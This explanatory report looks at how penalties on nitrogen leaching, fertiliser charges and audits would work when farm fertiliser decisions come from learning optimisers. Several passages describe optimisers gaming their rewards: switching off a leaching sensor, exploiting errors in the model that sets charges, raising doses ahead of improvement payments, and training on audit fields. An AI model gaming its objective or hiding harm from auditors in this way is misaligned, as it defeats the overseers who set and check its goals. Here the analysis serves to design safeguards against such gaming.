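Under the new route, Federated Farmers says, dairy farms had to cut their nitrogen loss by 20% from a 2012 baseline, or to the 75th percentile for their catchment (the level that three-quarters of farms stay below), whichever was lower. Vegetable growers faced a 35% cut. Farmers had two years from receiving consent to make these cuts. Many farms had changed hands since 2012, and the new owners often lacked the fertiliser, feed and livestock records needed to calculate the baseline. HortNZ, which represents growers, says the court recognised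 that Overseer has significant limitations for vegetable crops.

On 19 August 2026, ministers announced that the prescribed reductions would no longer apply. Farmers still need a consent, and Federated Farmers says they must show good practice and a nutrient management plan. The New Zealand Government's *Certainty for Waikato and Manawatū-Whanganui farmers* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the country is moving to a new planning system, which would soon replace the rules, and cites no new evidence against Overseer.

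The same announcement affected Waikato, a large dairy region to the north. The Environment Court had required dairy farms there to use Overseer if they had more than a low risk of nutrient losses. The government now intends to stop the stricter parts of the region's plan from applying during the transition. Tukaki (2026) reports in *14 Years of Work Put on Ice* that this could delay the plan until 2032. Existing controls on converting land to more intensive farming remain.

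### A program that pays for its measurements

Regulators choose what to measure in order to find pollution. A farm optimiser that chooses its own measurements has a different purpose, as an experiment in *To Measure or Not* illustrates. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis simulated Dutch winter wheat over 47 weeks. Each week, the program chose a nitrogen dose of up to 60 kg/ha, with a cap of 200 for the season, and decided which measurements to buy. It always received the weather and the crop's growth stage for free. Its reward was:

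weekly reward = grain growth − 2 × nitrogen applied − 10 for each fertiliser trip − cost of measurements

One point equals one kilogram of wheat per hectare. The researchers deducted more points for measurements that are harder to make. They also offered a random number that contained no information, to test whether the program would learn to ignore it.

| Measurement | Realistic cost (kg of wheat/ha) | Purchases per season when free | Purchases per season at realistic cost |
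|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 5 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Soil moisture | 5 | 25.2 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 | 26.9 | 0.3 |
| Weight of the crop above ground | 25 | 24.2 | 0.2 |
| Random number | 10 | 23.5 | 0.2 |

When measurements were free, the program took each one in about half of all weeks, including the useless one. When they had a cost, it mostly measured leaf area and soil moisture, typically starting near flowering. It measured soil nitrogen, the reading most closely related to future leaching, only about once every three seasons.

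This was a sensible choice for growing wheat. With realistic measurement costs, the median yield was 7.46 t/ha, compared with 7.30 under standard practice and 7.86 when measurements were free. The purchases in the table cost about 77 kg of wheat per hectare, roughly half the 160 kg gain over standard practice. When every measurement cost 60 kg, the program bought almost none, and the yield fell to 6.63 t/ha. The advantage over standard practice is uncertain because yields varied widely between years and training runs.

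The experiment also made measuring easier than it is on a farm. Every reading was exact and immediate, whereas a real soil sample has to go to a laboratory.

Better information did not reduce fertiliser use. The program learned to apply the full 200 kg/ha in every cost scenario. More of that nitrogen was presumably wasted when yields were low, but the reward had no term for leaching and fell only because of the lost grain.

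In general, a measurement is worth buying only if it can change a decision:

value of a measurement = best expected reward with it − best expected reward without it

Suppose a sensor can tell the program whether the coming weeks will be leaky or dry, which are equally likely. The program can apply 150 or 200 kg/ha:

| | Reward in dry weeks | Reward in leaky weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kg/ha, no leaching penalty | 1,000 | 900 |
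| 150 kg/ha, no leaching penalty | 960 | 860 |
| 200 kg/ha, with leaching penalty | 1,000 | 700 |
| 150 kg/ha, with leaching penalty | 960 | 800 |

Without the penalty, 200 kg/ha is better in both cases, so the sensor can't improve the program's score. With the penalty but no sensor, the program would apply 150 kg/ha and score 880 points on average. With the sensor, it could match the dose to the conditions and score 900, so the reading is worth 20 points.

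The penalty for leaching has to apply whether or not the optimiser measures it. If the penalty covered only leaching recorded by the optimiser's own sensor, the optimiser could avoid it by leaving the sensor off, even if readings were free. A farmer whose bill depends on a voluntary drain sensor has the same incentive. Regulators, not the optimiser, therefore need to control where and when measurements are taken.

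## Which penalty suits an optimiser whose harm is diffuse?

A penalty on modelled leaching suits diffuse harm best, provided the model uses soil data from the field itself and someone other than the vendor checks its estimates against water measurements. A surcharge on fertiliser is easier to enforce and works almost as well where soils are similar. A charge on the pollution in a shared river suits learning programs least, because each program's effect can't be separated from everyone else's. Simulations support parts of this answer, but the advice on monitoring is mostly inferred from the history of farm regulation.

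### Turning policies into objectives

Each policy in the earlier sections has a counterpart in an optimiser's objective. The last column of the table shows whether researchers have tried the counterpart on optimisers or the case for it relies on evidence from human farmers.

| Policy | In the optimiser's objective | Monitoring it needs | Likeliest way of failing | Tested on optimisers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
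| Input charge | A higher fertiliser price | Fertiliser sales | Charges clay and sand alike; shifts use to manure or water | Yes, in simulation |
| Surplus levy | A penalty on nitrogen supplied minus nitrogen harvested | Records of both | Errors in the records; soil mining if the allowance is too low | Yes, in simulation |
| Application limit | A constraint on the dose | Records of every field's dose | No reason to improve below the limit | Yes, in simulation |
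| Modelled-loss charge | A penalty calculated by a simulator | Soil, weather and every practice in the model | The optimiser exploits the model's errors | The penalty yes, the exploitation no |
| Ambient charge | Own profit minus a charge on shared pollution | Sensors in the shared water | Each farm's effect is too small to learn from | Only shared rewards in simple games |

An input charge can miss the input that matters most. In *Second-Best Tax Policies to Reduce Nonpoint Source Pollution*, Larson, Helfand and House (1996) simulated lettuce in California's Salinas Valley and looked for the cheapest single tax to cut leaching from 114 to 91 kg/ha. Taxing irrigation water cost society less than taxing nitrogen under all three yield formulas they used. They also show that a tax on one input can increase pollution if farmers switch to another polluting input. An optimiser that controls both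 water and fertiliser could make that switch, and in the Florida maize simulation leaching rose when water was free.

The effect of a uniform rule also depends on the land. *Spatial Heterogeneity and the Choice of Instruments to Control Nonpoint Pollution* points out that a uniform limit on a chemical may do nothing on land that already receives little of it, while a uniform tax may stop some farmers from using it at all.

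### Clay and sand

An invented example shows how much a uniform penalty can lose. One hectare of clay and one of sand give the same profit, in euros, from a nitrogen dose of x kg:

profit = 2.6x − 0.0072x²

Clay leaches 5% of the dose and sand 30%, and each leached kilogram does €5 of damage. An extra kilogram of fertiliser therefore does €0.25 of damage on clay and €1.50 on sand. The uniform charge in the table is the average of the two, €0.875. The table shows profit before any charge, and its figures are rounded.

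| Objective | Dose on clay (kg) | Dose on sand (kg) | Total leached (kg) | Total profit (€) | Damage (€) | Profit minus damage (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 181 | 181 | 63 | 469 | 316 | 153 |
| Uniform charge of €0.875 per kg | 120 | 120 | 42 | 416 | 210 | 207 |
| Penalty based on each soil | 163 | 76 | 31 | 389 | 155 | 234 |

The uniform charge achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain, all of it on the sand. On the clay it does more harm than good, because the farmer gives up €27 of profit to prevent €15 of damage. The sand also still leaches too much nitrate under this charge. If 300 mm of water a year drains through the field, that water contains 12 mg of nitrate nitrogen per litre, above the American drinking-water limit of 10 mg. The soil-based penalty lowers the concentration to 7.6 mg.

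Helfand and House (1995), in *Regulating Nonpoint-Source Pollution Under Heterogeneous Conditions*, argue that uniform rules on inputs cannot be the cheapest solution when sources pollute differently.

Suppose a vendor adds a leaching penalty, but its simulator assumes average soil everywhere. The simulator calculates that 17.5% of the dose leaches, so a penalty of €5 per kilogram leached becomes €0.875 per kilogram of fertiliser. The program recommends 120 kg on both soils, because the penalty has the same effect as an input charge.

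This program would pass the test suggested earlier for commercial tools, because raising the assumed harm per kilogram lowers its dose. An auditor also has to change the soil from clay to sand and keep everything else the same. If the dose stays at 120 kg, the penalty does not account for where the nitrogen goes.

A surplus levy has the same weakness. If every extra kilogram of fertiliser adds 0.4 kg of nitrogen to the harvest on both soils, it adds 0.6 kg to the surplus. A levy of €1.46 per kilogram of surplus then costs the farmer €0.875 per kilogram of fertiliser, and the best dose is again 120 kg. Separate application limits of 163 and 76 kg would match the soil-based penalty without collecting money, but the regulator would have to recalculate them whenever crop or fertiliser prices changed.

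### A test on a trained recommender

Mandrini, Pittelkow and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Trade-Offs Between Profit, Yield, and the Environmental Footprint*, ran the closest test of these policies on an optimiser. They simulated 30 years of crop results for 4,270 Illinois fields that alternate maize and soybeans. Using data from 240 of the fields, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to recommend the most profitable nitrogen dose. It bases its recommendations on soil conditions and the weather until the maize has five leaves.

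The researchers retrained the program for each policy and tested it on the other 4,030 fields, always in a year left out of the training data. The table shows what it took to cut leaching by about 20%. The cost is the farmers' lost profit after the government returns all the money it collects.

| Policy | Level needed | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Money collected ($/ha) | Cost ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
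| None | – | 176 | – | – |
| Higher fertiliser price | 2.6 times the current price | 143 | 179 | 33 |
| Leaching fee | $13.20 per kg above a regional threshold | 144 | 138 | 30 |
| Fee on nitrogen balance | $1.80 per kg above a regional threshold | 142 | 52 | 35 |
| Equal percentage cut | 18.5% | 143 | 0 | 37 |

The leaching fee was the cheapest, but the higher fertiliser price cost only 10% more. In the clay and sand example, cutting leaching to 31 kg with equal doses on both soils would cost about 50% more than with doses matched to each soil. The benefit of a targeted penalty therefore depends on how much leaching varies between fields, and on whether the program can identify the fields that leach most early in the season.

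The leaching fee had two other advantages. It reduced leaching the most in fields that leaked the most, and it was the only policy under which those fields lost more profit than others. Mandrini and colleagues also expect the fee, unlike a fertiliser tax, to encourage cover crops that catch nitrate even where the crops do not reduce the need for fertiliser. They warn that the loss of income on leaky fields would make the fee politically harder to introduce.

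Nitrogen balance (here, fertiliser nitrogen minus nitrogen in the grain) was a poor guide to leaching. When every field received the same dose, it explained less than 2% of the variation in leaching. Northern Illinois had lower balances than the south but more leaching, because northern soils release more nitrogen from organic matter.

The researchers charged northern farms for any nitrogen balance above −55 kg/ha so that the balance fee would affect them as much as southern farms. An optimiser facing that fee saves money by depleting the soil. The published averages imply that, under the balance fee, northern maize removed about 21 kg/ha more nitrogen than the fertiliser supplied, and the other three policies led to similar deficits. As in the Dutch wheat simulation, any penalty that works only by lowering the fertiliser dose needs a separate check on soil reserves.

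The study tested a best case for the leaching fee. The same crop simulator produced the training data, calculated the fee and measured the result, so the program was never tested with a fee based on a different model or on measurements of real water. The study also assumed that monitoring costs nothing.

The study also helps set the size of the penalty, with a damage estimate of $16.10 per kilogram of leached nitrogen. That lies between the roughly $4 that Tao and colleagues charged their maize program and the $24 in the Michigan study. *Managing nitrogen in maize production for societal gain* calculates that adding each county's pollution costs to the price of fertiliser would cut nitrogen use per hectare in the Midwest by 63%. Yields would fall by 14%, but farmers' profits would rise by 13%, because they would buy less fertiliser and scarcer maize would sell for more. A program trained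 at a fixed maize price would therefore apply too little fertiliser once prices rose.

### How software differs from farmers

A farmer can respond to a fertiliser tax on the day it starts, but a program trained at the old price will keep recommending the old dose until somebody retrains it or gives it the new price. A regulator who taxes fertiliser therefore also needs vendors to update their products, or must require the program's objective to include the penalty.

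Software may find loopholes much faster than farmers. Dutch farmers took several years to discover the weaknesses of the MINAS surplus levy, whereas the Dutch wheat program found its just-before-harvest trick during training. Nobody appears to have tested whether commercial fertiliser software exploits real regulations, so the comparison is an inference from one simulation.

An optimiser could easily game payments for improvement. The USDA Economic Research Service warns that a subsidy measured from current pollution gives firms a reason to pollute more before the scheme starts. Suppose a government pays €0.875 a year for every kilogram by which a farm's dose falls below this year's. In the example above, raising this year's dose from 181 to 221 kg costs €12 in profit and earns an extra €35 in every later year. An optimiser that plans several years ahead would raise the dose unless the regulator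 based the benchmark on records from before the announcement.

In other ways, software is easier to regulate than farmers. Fear of a bad year and mistaken beliefs about how pollution moves can both distort farmers' response to an ambient charge. A vendor can avoid both problems in a program by training it on average reward and giving it the regulator's pollution model. But the farmer still pays the charge, and may reject advice that is right on average but ruinous in a wet year.

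An optimiser can also log every reading, recommendation and software version. These logs would be far more detailed than the annual reports that California's growers file, and an auditor could rerun an old decision to see what would have changed it.

A simple cap on the dose suits software, because a program can learn a rule about single applications more easily than a limit on the season's surplus, as in the Dutch simulation. A cap would also have stopped the Florida program's runaway doses when nitrogen was free. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Economics of Water Quality Protection* argues for combining instruments because farm pollution varies so much. One such combination would be a loss penalty to guide ordinary decisions, with a cap to limit the damage if the penalty is wrong.

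### Can optimisers learn from a shared reward?

Under an ambient charge, each optimiser's reward would be its own farm's profit minus a charge on all the nitrate in the river. An optimiser that learns would have to infer from experience how its own doses affect that charge. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose 500 one-hectare fields, half clay and half sand, drain into one river and already receive the best doses from the example. If one sandy field cuts its dose by 10 kg, it leaches 3 kg less, which lowers its bill by €15. If weather gives the total load a standard deviation of 10%, the bill has a standard deviation of about €3,900. The program would need over half a million seasons at each dose for the €15 saving to be twice its standard error. If the field paid only for its own leaching, with the same 10% variation, the program would need about five seasons at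 each dose.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, measured this kind of delay in a game. Each week, 168 programs chose one of seven nights to visit a bar that was best when neither empty nor crowded. The researchers compared three rewards:

- **Shared reward.** Every program received the total for the whole group. The group reached the best result, but took 1,250 weeks in one version of the game and 6,500 in another.
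- **Equal split.** The programs that chose a night divided that night's reward between them. Results were poor and got worse over time.
- **Difference reward.** Each program received the group's total minus what the total would have been without it. The group reached the best result five times as fast as with the shared reward in the first version, and more than 30 times as fast in the second.

On a farm, a week in the bar game corresponds to a growing season, so the training would have to take place in a simulator. A difference reward could work there, because the simulator can replay the same weather with and without one farm's fertiliser. But when every leached kilogram does €5 of damage, the difference reward is simply:

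own profit − €5 × own leaching

The difference reward amounts to the modelled-loss penalty again. It lets an optimiser learn from a shared reward, but calculating it requires a figure for each farm's own leaching, which an ambient charge was meant to make unnecessary.

A map of which farms affect which water would help. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) have each program learn only from rewards that its actions could already have affected. By their formula, if 100 farms drain into 20 separate streams, five to each, learning needs at most about a twentieth of the data it would need if every farm learned from the total for all 100. But their method assumes that each program's own reward is known, and a river sensor measures only the farms' combined effect. The method also gives little weight to slow effects. With a discount factor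 of 0.95 a year, harm that reaches a well after 30 years counts for 21% of its value.

The same difficulty arises in newer work on language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that one final reward spread over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps gives each decision a weak and noisy signal. If 500 farms each made one decision a week for 30 weeks, a single annual river reading would have to account for 15,000 decisions. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that difference rewards identified the decisive contributions within a team better than a method that averages each member's effect over many possible teams.

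*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested a tax on learning programs. In one of its games, up to five programs earn points by picking apples, but waste builds up in an aquifer and stops the apples from growing. Clearing the waste earns nothing. The researchers added a central planner that takes a share of each program's reward and redistributes it, and trained the planner to maximise the group's total reward. In one run with five programs, two picked apples full time and were taxed heavily, one cleaned full time and received large transfers, and two did some of each.

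The game shows that learning programs can respond well to a tax that reflects the harm they do. But the planner had access to the whole map and every action, information a farm regulator lacks. Hua and colleagues name a decentralised version as future work.

### One vendor for a whole catchment

A vendor that advises every farm along a river could solve the credit assignment problem in its own simulator. But its program would then act like the cooperating farms in the earlier two-farm example, and the full ambient charge would make it cut fertiliser too much. If the program maximised the combined profit of the clay and sand farms while each paid €5 for every kilogram in the river, it would apply 146 kg on the clay and nothing on the sand. Profit minus damage would be €190, worse than under the uniform fertiliser charge. Halving the charge would restore the best doses of 163 and 76 kg.

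Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, show that a regulator who cannot tell whether polluters cooperate will set the charge too high for groups that do and too low for groups that do not. They propose letting groups choose between a low ambient charge, which cooperative groups would pick, and an individual tax with costly monitoring, which other groups would pick. When software manages the farms, the regulator may not have to guess, because inspecting the program's objective would show whether it maximises each farm's profit or their combined profit. This is an inference, and it fails if the vendor can switch objectives after the inspection.

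A dominant vendor also makes errors more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting programs built on the same language model made errors with a correlation of about 0.68. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

The same arithmetic applies to fertiliser. Suppose each of 1,000 farms receives a recommendation with a random error whose standard deviation is 20 kg/ha. If the errors are independent, the average dose across the catchment is typically wrong by 0.6 kg/ha. If they have a correlation of 0.68, it is typically wrong by about 16 kg/ha.

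Buying from several vendors may do little to reduce shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Individual farmers also have little reason to prefer variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each user, but its correlated failures can leave society worse off.

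These figures come from forecasting, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation between fertiliser recommenders. Anyone measuring it would need to choose the baseline carefully, because *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excessive agreement can almost disappear under a different one. Two good programs should both recommend less nitrogen on sand, and both will be wrong after a storm that no forecast predicted. The useful baseline is what independent advisers would have recommended from the same information.

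An error shared across farms is easier for the regulator to detect, because it shows up in regional fertiliser sales, where scattered errors would cancel out. One update can then correct it on every farm, although an update to New Zealand's Overseer model put many farms over their limits at once.

### Comparing ways to audit an optimiser

Regulators have little direct evidence on auditing farm software. The table combines lessons from farm regulation with the few relevant tests on learning programs.

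| Audit | What it can reveal | What it misses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, before use | A missing penalty, one too small to matter, or one that ignores soil | Poor training, later changes | Inference, supported by simulations |
| Decision logs | Broken rules, changes after updates, false reports | Losses that the data do not record | Inference from farm records |
| Independent water samples | Losses that every model leaves out | Which farm caused them, and recent improvements | Policy record |
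| Separate enforcement model | Exploitation of errors in the training simulator | Errors that both models share | Inference, with a partial test on chat models |

An auditor should test the finished program, because its reward function doesn't reliably show how much leaching it will cause. In the Florida simulation, the program trained with a leaching penalty caused slightly more leaching than the one trained on profit alone. The auditor should run the program on a set of test fields, changing the soil, the assumed damage and the weather one at a time. The vendor should not know the test fields in advance, because it could train the program to do well on them.

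Logs let an auditor check afterwards whether a program followed the rules. If a program breaks a rule in 1% of its decisions, a random sample of 300 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. But the log records only what the program recommended, and the farmer may have spread something else, so the auditor also needs spreader data and fertiliser receipts. Sending the logs to the regulator as they are made would stop a vendor from editing them later.

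Water sampling is the only one of the four checks that does not depend on the vendor's data or on a model. It is too slow and expensive to use for setting most farms' bills, but a regulator can use it to test the simulator on a few randomly chosen fields. Drained fields would give the quickest results. The vendor should not choose the sites or dates, and its programs should not train on the results. In the chat-model experiments described earlier, the main judge missed some harm, and Lee and colleagues could detect it only because they had kept another judge out of the reward.

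Unlike other penalties, a charge on modelled losses lets the optimiser exploit errors in the model, and a separate enforcement model helps the regulator detect this. Suppose the training simulator wrongly calculates that sand leaches only 10% of fertiliser applied in June, when the true figure is 30%. The optimiser moves its applications to June and raises the dose from 76 to 146 kg. The leaching damage would be €73 according to the simulator and €182 according to a different model that assumes a 25% loss, while the true damage is €219. The second model is also wrong, but the regulator can use the gap between the two estimates to decide where to take water samples.

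Keeping the enforcement model secret would make it harder to exploit, but it would also weaken the charge. The Economic Research Service points out that a charge on modelled runoff works only if farmers understand how their decisions affect it, so it suggests giving them access to the model. Even if the model is secret, a vendor that receives enough bills can train its program on them to predict future charges.

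The regulator could calculate bills with a published model and use an unpublished model and water samples only for audits. If an audit found an error, the regulator would correct the published model for future seasons but leave past bills unchanged. Farmers could then plan around a known charge, and an optimiser that exploited an error would profit from it only until the next correction.
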